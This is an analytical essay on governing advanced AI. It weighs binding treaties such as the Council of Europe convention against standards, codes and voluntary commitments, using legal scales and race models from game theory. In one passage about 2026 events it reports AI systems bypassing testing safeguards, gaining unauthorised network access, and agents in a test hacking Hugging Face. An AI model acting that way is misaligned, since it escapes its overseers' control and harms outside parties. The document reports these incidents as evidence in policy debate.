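# Binding international rules or softer tools first? Priorities in governing advanced AI

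## What is being ranked, and what does priority mean?

The governance of advanced AI covers the laws, agreements, standards and promises that governments, companies and international bodies use to try to limit the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, often called frontier AI, and their expected successors. People who want these systems governed disagree about where to begin. Some put a binding international agreement first, because national rules apply only within one country and promises can lapse. Others start with standards, codes and voluntary commitments, which take less time to agree and draw in more participants. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because people use the words "binding" and "priority" in several senses.

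### The instruments

A treaty is an agreement under international law between states and sometimes bodies such as the European Union (EU). It binds only the parties that have formally accepted it, and it generally reaches companies only through the measures those parties take at home. A state that breaches a treaty is legally responsible even if the breach was unintentional. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that only a state injured by the breach may complain, and that it can ask for restitution, money or an apology. Because these remedies are often hard to get, international law also lets the injured state take limited measures of its own, such as suspending aid or withdrawing an equivalent trade concession.

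Governments also issue political declarations, which state shared aims but create no legal duty. More than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at the AI summit of February 2026. A government that ignores such a declaration faces criticism and perhaps diplomatic pressure, but no legal claim from other states. Recommendations by international organisations work similarly. The AI recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, commits governments politically to do their best to follow it.

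A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds the people and firms it covers, and courts or agencies can impose fines, issue orders or award damages when someone breaks it. A ministry or agency can make regulations under a statute if the legislature has given it that power. These regulations bind in the same way, though in many countries a court can strike one down if the agency went beyond its powers. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, which several ministries and regulators issued together, are an example. The EU's AI Act is called a "Regulation", but the Union's own legislature passed it, so it counts as a statute here. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an act needs no further national law to take effect and binds private companies in the single market directly, whereas most international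 law addresses governments.

Technical standards are agreed specifications for building, testing or managing a system. The best-known AI standards come from a joint committee of two non-governmental bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards institutes. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme on development and diplomacy, counts 60 countries on that committee, each with one vote. A firm that does not follow a standard may lose a certificate or a customer, but it breaks the law only where a statute or contract requires the standard.

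A code of practice is a detailed set of measures that firms may sign up to. Regulators, companies and outside experts often draft it together. Its legal weight depends on what law, if any, supports it. The EU's code for general-purpose AI gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, so a firm that abandons the code must still meet the Act's requirements and show this by other means. No such law supports the code of conduct that the Group of Seven (G7) governments issued in 2023.

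Company commitments, such as the safety promises AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit, come last. The company writes or accepts the terms, only the company is committed, and no court or regulator can enforce the promise itself. A company that breaks its promise risks damage to its reputation.

### Binding is a matter of degree

Lawyers commonly divide these instruments into hard law, which creates legal duties, and soft law. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* defines soft law as non-binding norms, principles and guidelines that aim to influence behaviour but lack direct legal enforcement. The division is useful, but it puts a vague treaty without a court in the same category as a tax code. Below, "binding" always means that a rule creates a legal duty.

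Abbott and colleagues replace the two categories with three scales. One is obligation, the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. It ranges from an unconditional duty that its makers plainly meant to be law down to an express denial of any such intent. The many softer forms in between include duties to "endeavour" or "seek to promote", and duties qualified by escape clauses or reservations. Most arms control treaties, for example, let a party withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

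Precision is how exactly the rule specifies in advance the conduct it requires. A more precise rule is not always stricter. In their example, drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

Delegation is the authority that the parties give to someone else to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes or make further rules. It ranges from bargaining among the parties, through mediation and arbitration, to courts whose judgments are binding.

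The scales vary independently, so there are eight combinations if each is either high or low. Abbott and colleagues rank them roughly, giving the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision. Vague rules with a strong court rank nearly as hard as precise ones because the court fills in the detail over time, as courts did with American and European competition law. Without such a court, the states that a vague rule is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves, so vagueness weakens a treaty more than a statute.

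In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a framework convention on AI, a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the detail for later. Once in force, it would score high on obligation, though with some room for choice, and low on precision, because it states principles that each party carries out through its own law. It would also score low on delegation. Its Conference of the Parties would interpret the text and follow its implementation, but Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, stresses that this body is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. Abbott and colleagues give the 1985 ozone convention the same profile.

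ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage their AI systems, has almost the opposite profile to the convention. Obligation is low, since adoption is voluntary. Precision is fairly high, because the standard has clauses on risk assessment, controls and monitoring that an auditor can check, although these cover the organisation's procedures and do not set how safe a model must be. Delegation is low, because an auditor can refuse a certificate but cannot decide a dispute between states or compel a firm that never applied. The standard offers a compliance officer more practical guidance than the convention does, but only the convention could give one government a legal claim on another.

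None of these scores measures strictness or success. A declaration can contain the same words as a treaty, and Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could study whether more legal form produces more compliance. They also don't claim that harder law is better in general. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) uses "soft" for any arrangement that is weak on one or more of the three scales, so a binding but vague treaty is soft by its definition, though most lawyers would call it hard.

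### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A treaty designed to be binding may also not bind anyone yet. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that, where a treaty requires ratification, signature authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the process, but does not amount to consent to be bound. Signature does oblige a state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state accepts the treaty's duties later, when it ratifies, usually after parliament or another domestic body has approved. The treaty enters into force, and becomes law for the states that have ratified it, once the conditions it sets are met.

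The gap can be long. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, dates from May 1969 but did not come into force until January 1980, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is in that gap now. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had consented earlier that year by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, at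 least three of them by its own member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more were still needed, including at least three from members. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait from the fifth ratification. If that ratification came on 10 December 2026, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Mujib Jimoh, the international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls this condition "expressive hard law". The agreement has the form of a treaty, but so far it has served mostly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing, and the text is so broad that signing alone does not force them to make detailed changes at home.

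Entry into force would solve only part of this, because the convention's duties leave parties wide discretion. Private companies build most advanced AI, and a party may either apply the convention's principles to them directly or address the risks they create through other measures. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* traces this choice to a compromise between EU and American priorities. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to private actors, Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures", and the EU points mainly to its AI Act. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention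 took on no duty aimed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

States tend to choose imprecise wording deliberately when they disagree about the norms or want to protect their autonomy, and a more precise text might attract fewer signatories. Anyone who calls for a binding treaty therefore still has to say how precise it should be and who would judge a breach.

### Four senses of priority

In this debate, calling an instrument a priority means saying it should get some of the scarce time, money and political attention of the next few years. That claim can reflect four different judgements.

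An instrument may be *best if adopted*, meaning that it would reduce the danger more than the others would if each existed and worked roughly as its designers hope. This comparison leaves out how likely adoption is.

A tool may take priority because it is the *most urgent*, meaning that delaying it would do the most harm. A modest reporting rule can be more urgent than a far better instrument if a dangerous capability is a year away and the better instrument will be just as easy to adopt in five years.

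An instrument may come *first in sequence* because other instruments depend on it. A limit on an AI capability requires an agreed way to measure that capability, so a technical standard may come before a treaty even if everyone agrees the treaty is more important. States have started with both non-binding and binding instruments. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not legally binding, and the binding covenant on civil and political rights came later. To protect the ozone layer, states began with a binding but vague convention in 1985 and added the precise Montreal Protocol two years later.

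Finally, priority may mean the *best use of additional effort*, such as the next month of work or the next grant, given what everyone else is already doing. The value of that effort is roughly the increase it causes in the chance that an instrument is adopted, multiplied by the value of the instrument once it exists.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foundation officer has one year of a lawyer's time to assign. She thinks a sound treaty would reduce risk by 100 units, a good national statute by 30 and a testing standard by 5. She expects the lawyer to raise the treaty's chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, the statute's by one point and the standard's by ten, so the expected gains are 0.01, 0.3 and 0.5. She can therefore consistently rank the treaty first as an instrument and last as something to fund. If the same year went to the chief negotiator of a great power, it might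 raise the treaty's chance by a full point. The treaty's expected gain would then be 1, putting it first in both rankings. This calculation ignores how the instruments affect each other. A standard may make a treaty easier to reach, or a weak accord may reduce the pressure on governments to agree to a treaty.

### The main instruments in December 2026

The entries below follow Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, for most international texts and for the EU AI Act's dates. The ratification count is as of October.

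| Instrument | Addressee | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe framework convention on AI | States and the EU, on ratification | Treaty | 21 signatories, one ratification; not in force |
| EU AI Act | Firms and others that supply or use AI in the EU | Binding law | In force since August 2024; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign | Voluntary; recognised route to compliance with the AI Act | Published in 2025 |
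| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers of frontier AI | Binding statute | Enacted in 2025 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Providers of public-facing services | Binding regulation | Issued in 2023 |
| OECD Recommendation on AI | 47 adhering governments | Soft law | Adopted in 2019, revised in 2024 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Member states | Soft law | Adopted in 2021 |
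| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Developers of advanced AI | Voluntary | Issued in 2023; company reporting since 2025 |
| New Delhi Declaration | Endorsing states and organisations | Political declaration | Issued in February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | Voluntary technical standard | Published in 2023 |
| Seoul frontier safety commitments | Companies that joined | Voluntary commitment | Made in May 2024 |

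## Why do some writers put a binding international agreement first?

The case for putting a binding international agreement first starts from competition. Its defenders do not claim that treaties are quick to negotiate or certain to work. They think that much of the danger of advanced AI comes from a race between developers, and between the states that host them, and that weaker instruments cannot stop a race. Their reasoning has four steps:

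1. The worst harms would cross borders and might be irreversible.
2. Each developer or state gains by moving ahead while the others hold back.
3. A company's promise or a country's law does not restrain rivals abroad.
4. So only a rule that binds all the leading powers removes the incentive to move ahead.

The standard example of cross-border harm is an engineered pandemic, which would also reach countries that had banned the AI model that helped design the pathogen. Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international prohibitions, argues in its launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), that fragmented national efforts cannot manage a borderless technology. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) collect researchers' reasons for preferring international agreements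 to domestic rules. Besides the spread of harm, they list competitive pressure, which can lead states to neglect safety, and the global supply chain for AI hardware, which makes it hard for one country to check compliance alone.

Critics reject different steps of the argument. Those who think the danger is overstated reject the claim about catastrophic, irreversible harm. Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty but acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely or how near such scenarios are.

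Other writers question whether a country benefits from moving ahead alone. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. For example, one country can make progress in medical AI without setting another back.

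Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, disputes the claim that national law is too weak. In the Swiss news report *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch), he says that the EU and the American government could already restrain the leading developers by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer hacking, and by making developers liable. He adds that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and that the companies would carry on in the meantime. His argument is strongest while most of the leading developers are American firms that want European customers, and weaker for a developer that needs neither the American nor the European market.

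Even some writers who accept every earlier step reject the final one. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think that rival powers could deter each other without a treaty. If each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure, neither could safely rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

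### The race as a game

A simple model from game theory shows how much the case for a binding agreement depends on the claim that a state benefits from moving ahead alone. Each of two states chooses whether to race or to restrain its developers, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff.

| | B restrains | B races |
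|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy. B's position is the same, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises of restraint do not help, because a state that expects its rival to keep one still does better by racing.

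A national law fails here for a similar reason. If A prohibits racing at home and B does not, B races and gets 4, while A gets 0. A government that cared only about these payoffs would not pass the law, and would have reason to repeal it if it did.

If an agreement punishes racing, the expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the sanction. A side that races alone then gets 4 minus the expected penalty, compared with 3 from mutual restraint. If both sides race, each gets 1 minus the expected penalty, compared with 0 for showing restraint while the other races. Any expected penalty above 1 therefore makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

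A severe sanction may still be too weak if detection is unlikely. With a sanction of 5 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.5, and the payoff from racing alone is still 3.5. Raising the chance of detection to one in four increases the expected penalty to 1.25 and reduces the payoff to 2.75. A treaty with no inspectors and no sanctions leaves the payoffs almost unchanged, apart from any damage to a violator's reputation. Sabotage or export controls could also impose the penalty without a treaty, as advocates of deterrence propose.

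The result changes if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4 and the rest of the table stays the same. A state now prefers to restrain if its rival restrains (3 against 2), but it still prefers to race if its rival races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one half.

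Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each state will now restrain itself without the threat of punishment if it has good enough evidence that the other will do the same. A political declaration backed by inspections or shared test results might provide that evidence. An expected penalty of 0.4 would still help, because each state would then need only a 0.3 probability that the other will restrain itself, instead of 0.5.

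The case for binding force is therefore stronger in the prisoner's dilemma than in the assurance game, because a state expects to gain more by racing alone. This complicates the argument for people who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing such a technology. If every government believed him, they would see very little to gain from racing alone and would need far less coercion than his proposal includes.

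But some governments may not believe him. Suppose A accepts the danger and values racing alone at 2, while B thinks it can control what it builds and values racing alone at 4. B races whatever A does. A knows this and races too, because racing gives it 1 and holding back gives it 0, and the outcome is as bad as in the original dilemma. Evidence that changed B's estimate of the danger could then do as much as a sanction. In Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues reach a similar view from nuclear history. They doubt that the major powers will reach a multilateral agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what stability would mean and how collective restraint would benefit them.

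States' incentives may also differ from one prohibition to another. Letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons offers a government little advantage and obvious danger, and the United States and China have already said that humans should keep that decision. An AI system that can greatly improve itself might offer an enormous advantage. A declaration may therefore be enough to keep nuclear launch decisions with humans, but a halt to self-improvement would need something closer to the penalty described above.

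The model leaves out a lot by having only two players, treating each state as a single decision-maker, and letting them choose only once. If they chose repeatedly, each could punish the other's racing by racing in every later round. With the original payoffs, that threat can sustain restraint if each state values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. But the threat fails if the first state to win can prevent further rounds, as some people expect superintelligence would allow.

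Hatz describes a more detailed model by Stafford and colleagues, which combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with features of patent races. They found that investing in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner, and that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

### What the main proposals would do

The proposals differ in how much AI development they would stop. The campaign for red lines is the narrowest in form, seeking outright bans on particular uses, capabilities or behaviours of AI. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley launched it on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. At launch, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed, including ten Nobel laureates and some senior staff of AI companies. By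 mid-2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations.

Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines ask governments for clear, verifiable limits with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some of its examples restrict uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or killing without meaningful human control. Others restrict the systems themselves, for example by banning AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license and audit developers and punish violations, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance.

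The organisers call red lines feasible because they are the lowest common denominator on which rival governments can agree. That is a good reason to expect agreement on some lines, but it also limits what the agreement would add, because states most readily agree to prohibit what they have little wish to do.

Miotti wants a broader prohibition on any development of superintelligence. In his June 2026 essay in Persuasion, he proposes that the United States ban it at home and then work with other countries on an international agreement. Each party would prevent development on its own territory. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, the parties could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He thinks this could work because a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the supply of advanced chips, and because satellites can detect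 large data centres. He thinks the opportunity is temporary, since better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware may make such projects easier to hide. He repeated the call in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026).

It is hard to say when the proposed ban should apply to a project, because superintelligence is defined by what a finished system can do, and the ban has to stop the project before that system exists. Miotti's essay gives no technical threshold for doing so.

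Other drafters use the computation needed to train a model as a stand-in for its capabilities, because the two tend to rise together and regulators can estimate computation in advance. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues found a wide spread of thresholds in earlier proposals for international agreements. Miotti himself, with Akash Wasil, had suggested 10²¹ FLOP in 2023, while the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. A fixed limit becomes less protective as algorithms improve, because developers can then train an equally capable model with less computation. Miotti and Wasil proposed that governments meet at least once a year to revise the limit.

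Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, drafted an agreement based on such limits in late 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The parties would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The researchers want to keep existing AI applications available. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

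Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, which would let development continue under supervision unless auditors found a reason to stop it. AI safety institutes, which are public bodies, would set and revise a computation threshold. Developers above the threshold would have to submit their models to periodic testing during development, give testers enough access to examine the models' inner workings, and accept audits of their own security and management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

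| Proposal | What it would restrict | Trigger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Particular uses and behaviours, which diplomats would define | Someone crosses a line | National licensing and penalties; an international verification body |
| Miotti's ban | Development of superintelligence | No technical threshold | National bans; export controls and sanctions against outsiders |
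| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Computation limits for training; the subject of the research | Chip tracking, checks on chip use and legal bans |
| Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a computation threshold | Auditors find unacceptable risk | States ensure that development pauses |

Miotti and the Berkeley researchers design their proposals for a prisoner's dilemma, using close monitoring or punishment of anyone who races. The conditional treaty would also provide some assurance, because regular audits by institutes in several countries would give each government evidence about what its rivals were building.

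### The end-2026 deadline

The red-lines campaign calls in its central text for an international agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026. In its FAQ, it sets a lower target for the same date, which would not legally bind anyone even if met: either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement that launches negotiations for a treaty.

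As of 24 November 2026, news coverage gave no sign that governments had reached the agreement. At an AI safety summit in Barbados the day before, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to lay the groundwork by developing a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That deadline falls in late 2027, after Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026.

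The closest parallel to the ministerial statement came on 21 September, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for human control of frontier AI. There were 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, according to President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They asked for common standards and mandatory testing before deployment, and urged UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. But the appeal is not binding and does not define those thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, and it opened no treaty negotiations.

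Governments made little more progress on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's own examples. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening them at a UN conference in Geneva in November. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Both countries are developing such weapons, so some governments see a large gain in going ahead with what the agreement would prohibit. The outcome therefore fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the assurance game.

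The missed progress counts against the campaign's timetable. It is weaker evidence about whether an agreement would be worth having, which the objections below address. Whether the great powers would accept an agreement and could verify it is a separate problem.

### Would a ban give up too much?

One objection is that a prohibition would also stop AI from producing better medicine, science and economic growth. Campaigners answer that they want to stop only dangerous AI. The organisers of the Global Call say red lines would let safe innovation continue. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, also distinguishes controllable tools from the systems it wants to halt. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), says people can build controllable AI that drives discovery and cures disease.

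This answer works better for some prohibitions than for others. Refusing to let AI launch nuclear weapons doesn't hold back medical research, but a limit on training computation could, because the same large model might be able to help both a drug company and someone trying to make a weapon. And if superintelligence could be made safe, delaying it would also delay whatever good it might do.

Defenders of a ban reply that people can make up for a delay but cannot undo extinction. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the risk and on how much the delay reduces it. Suppose safe superintelligence is worth 100 if it comes now and 90 if it comes after a long ban, while catastrophe is worth 0. If the ban removed the risk entirely, it would be worthwhile when the risk of going ahead now was above 10 per cent. If it only halved the risk, that threshold would rise to about 18 per cent.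 These numbers are also invented, and someone who gives great weight to future generations would value catastrophe at far below 0, which would lower both thresholds. The example still shows why advocates of a ban have to explain what would make AI safer in the meantime.

### Would it concentrate power?

Several earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would give a few people a great deal of power by letting only a single international laboratory build the most advanced models. Whoever controlled that laboratory would control the technology that everyone else had given up. Scholefield and colleagues avoid this by giving international research institutes no exemption from their treaty.

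Another danger is inequality between states. Hatz notes that controlling chips through a "club" of technologically advanced countries risks creating or worsening global divisions, a complaint that critics also make about the nuclear regime. She cites Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. By their account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Miotti's proposed ban faces a similar suspicion. Its enforcement relies on a supply chain that, he says, Western countries and like-minded democracies control, and this could make the ban look unfair to the Chinese government.

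Poorer countries have a similar complaint. At the Barbados summit, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua. Participants proposed regional pools of computing power. Some treaty drafters similarly offer shared research or wider access to AI technology, partly to encourage states to join.

Advocates of an agreement can also point out that the present race concentrates power in a handful of companies that no electorate chose. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers the race as it is, but it does not answer a critic who wants stronger national regulation of those companies. The objection that an agreement would concentrate power is strongest against proposals for a central laboratory or a permanent club of chip-making states, and much weaker against a ban that applies equally to the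 states that write it.

### Is the danger overstated?

If advanced AI is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, a binding agreement of this kind is much less urgent. The current evidence gives sceptics some support. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science. They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who warns that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a system that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur build a biological weapon.

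Events in 2026 moved opinion the other way. The leaders who signed the September appeal cited AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer networks. According to Aguirre's institute, a UN-backed scientific panel warned in the same week that current safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) treat technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work.

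These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of present systems and that outsiders can be harmed as a result. They are much weaker evidence that superintelligence is near or that it would destroy humanity. The reports are also consistent with Spielkamp's view that governments have lost control of the companies more than anyone has lost control of the technology.

The conditional treaty partly addresses this uncertainty. If the danger is small, the auditors should find little and development should continue, with some delay and paperwork. If the danger is large, governments already have the power to stop development. But this works only if auditors can tell the two situations apart, and the British government's AI safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

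When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti expects that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it, and he suggests designing trials that would convince the public, such as an experiment on whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that their models are safe. An inconclusive audit would let development continue under the rule Righetti expects, but would stop it under Miotti and Wasil's. Two governments could sign the same conditional treaty with opposite expectations of its effect unless the text specified who bears the burden of proof.

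## Why do others start with standards, codes and voluntary commitments?

A treaty that has to settle thresholds, audits and the burden of proof takes years to negotiate, and AI systems keep changing in the meantime. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. This is the main reason many of them would start with standards, codes and voluntary commitments, which don't need legislation or ratification.

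Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, give two reasons why regulators fall behind. First, an American agency that wants to make a rule typically has to take public comments, analyse the rule's effects and consult other agencies. This can take years, and the agency may have to repeat the process to update the rule. Second, regulators do not work in the laboratories where developers build new systems, so they often learn of an advance well after it has happened.

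Both problems affected the EU's AI Act. European officials spent more than a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would serve a particular purpose. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything, and it passed 100 million users within two months. Lawmakers had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose AI, although OpenAI had been releasing versions of the underlying model for years. Mueller and Yoo expect a similar lag with computation thresholds, because officials can amend them only through formal procedures.

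Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that the people who write a guideline or private standard can revise it when the technology changes and drop it if it fails. Companies in different countries can also follow the same guideline, whereas a statute generally applies only within one country. His colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez adds in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (2021) that almost anyone can start a soft law programme. Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) reviews defenders of soft law who argue that governments may promise more when no court can hold them to it.

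Marchant cites nanotechnology as an example of waiting for hard law. Around 2006, he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only hard law could govern it. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

Soft law on AI multiplied quickly. Marchant and Gutierrez compiled a database of 634 programmes published by the end of 2019, about 90 per cent of which dated from 2017 to 2019, according to Tech Monitor. Governments had started 36 per cent, so soft law is not just companies regulating themselves. About two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met. The database is good evidence that organisations can publish guidelines quickly, but it does not show that the guidelines changed what developers built.

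### First choice or fallback?

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, recommend similar tools for a different reason. They would rather have an international regime with enforcement powers, and write that "a treaty would be preferable". They turn to soft law because governments are not creating that regime fast enough.

One proposed framework has five parts. Only one, a body with limited powers to promote compliance with global standards, needs a treaty. The other four are a technical organisation that tracks which rules are gaining acceptance, a toolbox for certifying that organisations meet standards, software that helps with audits, and a Global AI Observatory. The observatory would keep a database of incidents, register the AI systems with the largest effects on society, draft model laws and publish an annual report. If governments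 later agreed on a treaty, they could build on this work.

Marchant's position is close to this. He accepts that people might ideally prefer hard law, and in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* he calls soft law a "second-best approach". Mueller and Yoo also use "second-best", but they mean that no perfect form of governance is available. Among the imperfect forms, they think private standards do better than traditional regulation because standards draw on more expertise, adapt faster and spread more easily across borders. Adam Thierer, writing for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes technology regulation, goes furthest. He thinks preventive regulation would stifle innovation, and he would generally rely on soft law, together with lawsuits after harm occurs.

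These differences would matter if a treaty became attainable. Wallach and colleagues would want governments to sign it, while Thierer's objections to preventive rules would still apply. Someone who favours standards only because treaties are slow has no reason to oppose a treaty that governments are ready to accept.

### How fast is each instrument?

The dates below come partly from *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance* (Johnson and Bowman, 2021) and partly from the instruments themselves.

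| Instrument | Starting point | Agreement | Time taken | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul frontier safety commitments | First AI safety summit, November 2023 | May 2024 | About 6 months | Depends on each company |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Release of ChatGPT, late 2022 | 2023 | About a year at most | Binding since 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Draft law, spring 2021 | June 2024 | About 3 years | In stages; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
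| Council of Europe convention | Secretary General raises the idea, early 2019 | Opened for signature in 2024 | About 5 years | Not in force in October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC form their AI committee, 2017 | 2023 | About 6 years | Depends on each organisation |

The comparison is rough because the starting points differ. The ISO figure, for example, covers all of the committee's early years, and the committee had finished nine other standards by November 2021. Still, the company commitments clearly took the least time to agree, and the international standard was no faster than the EU's law.

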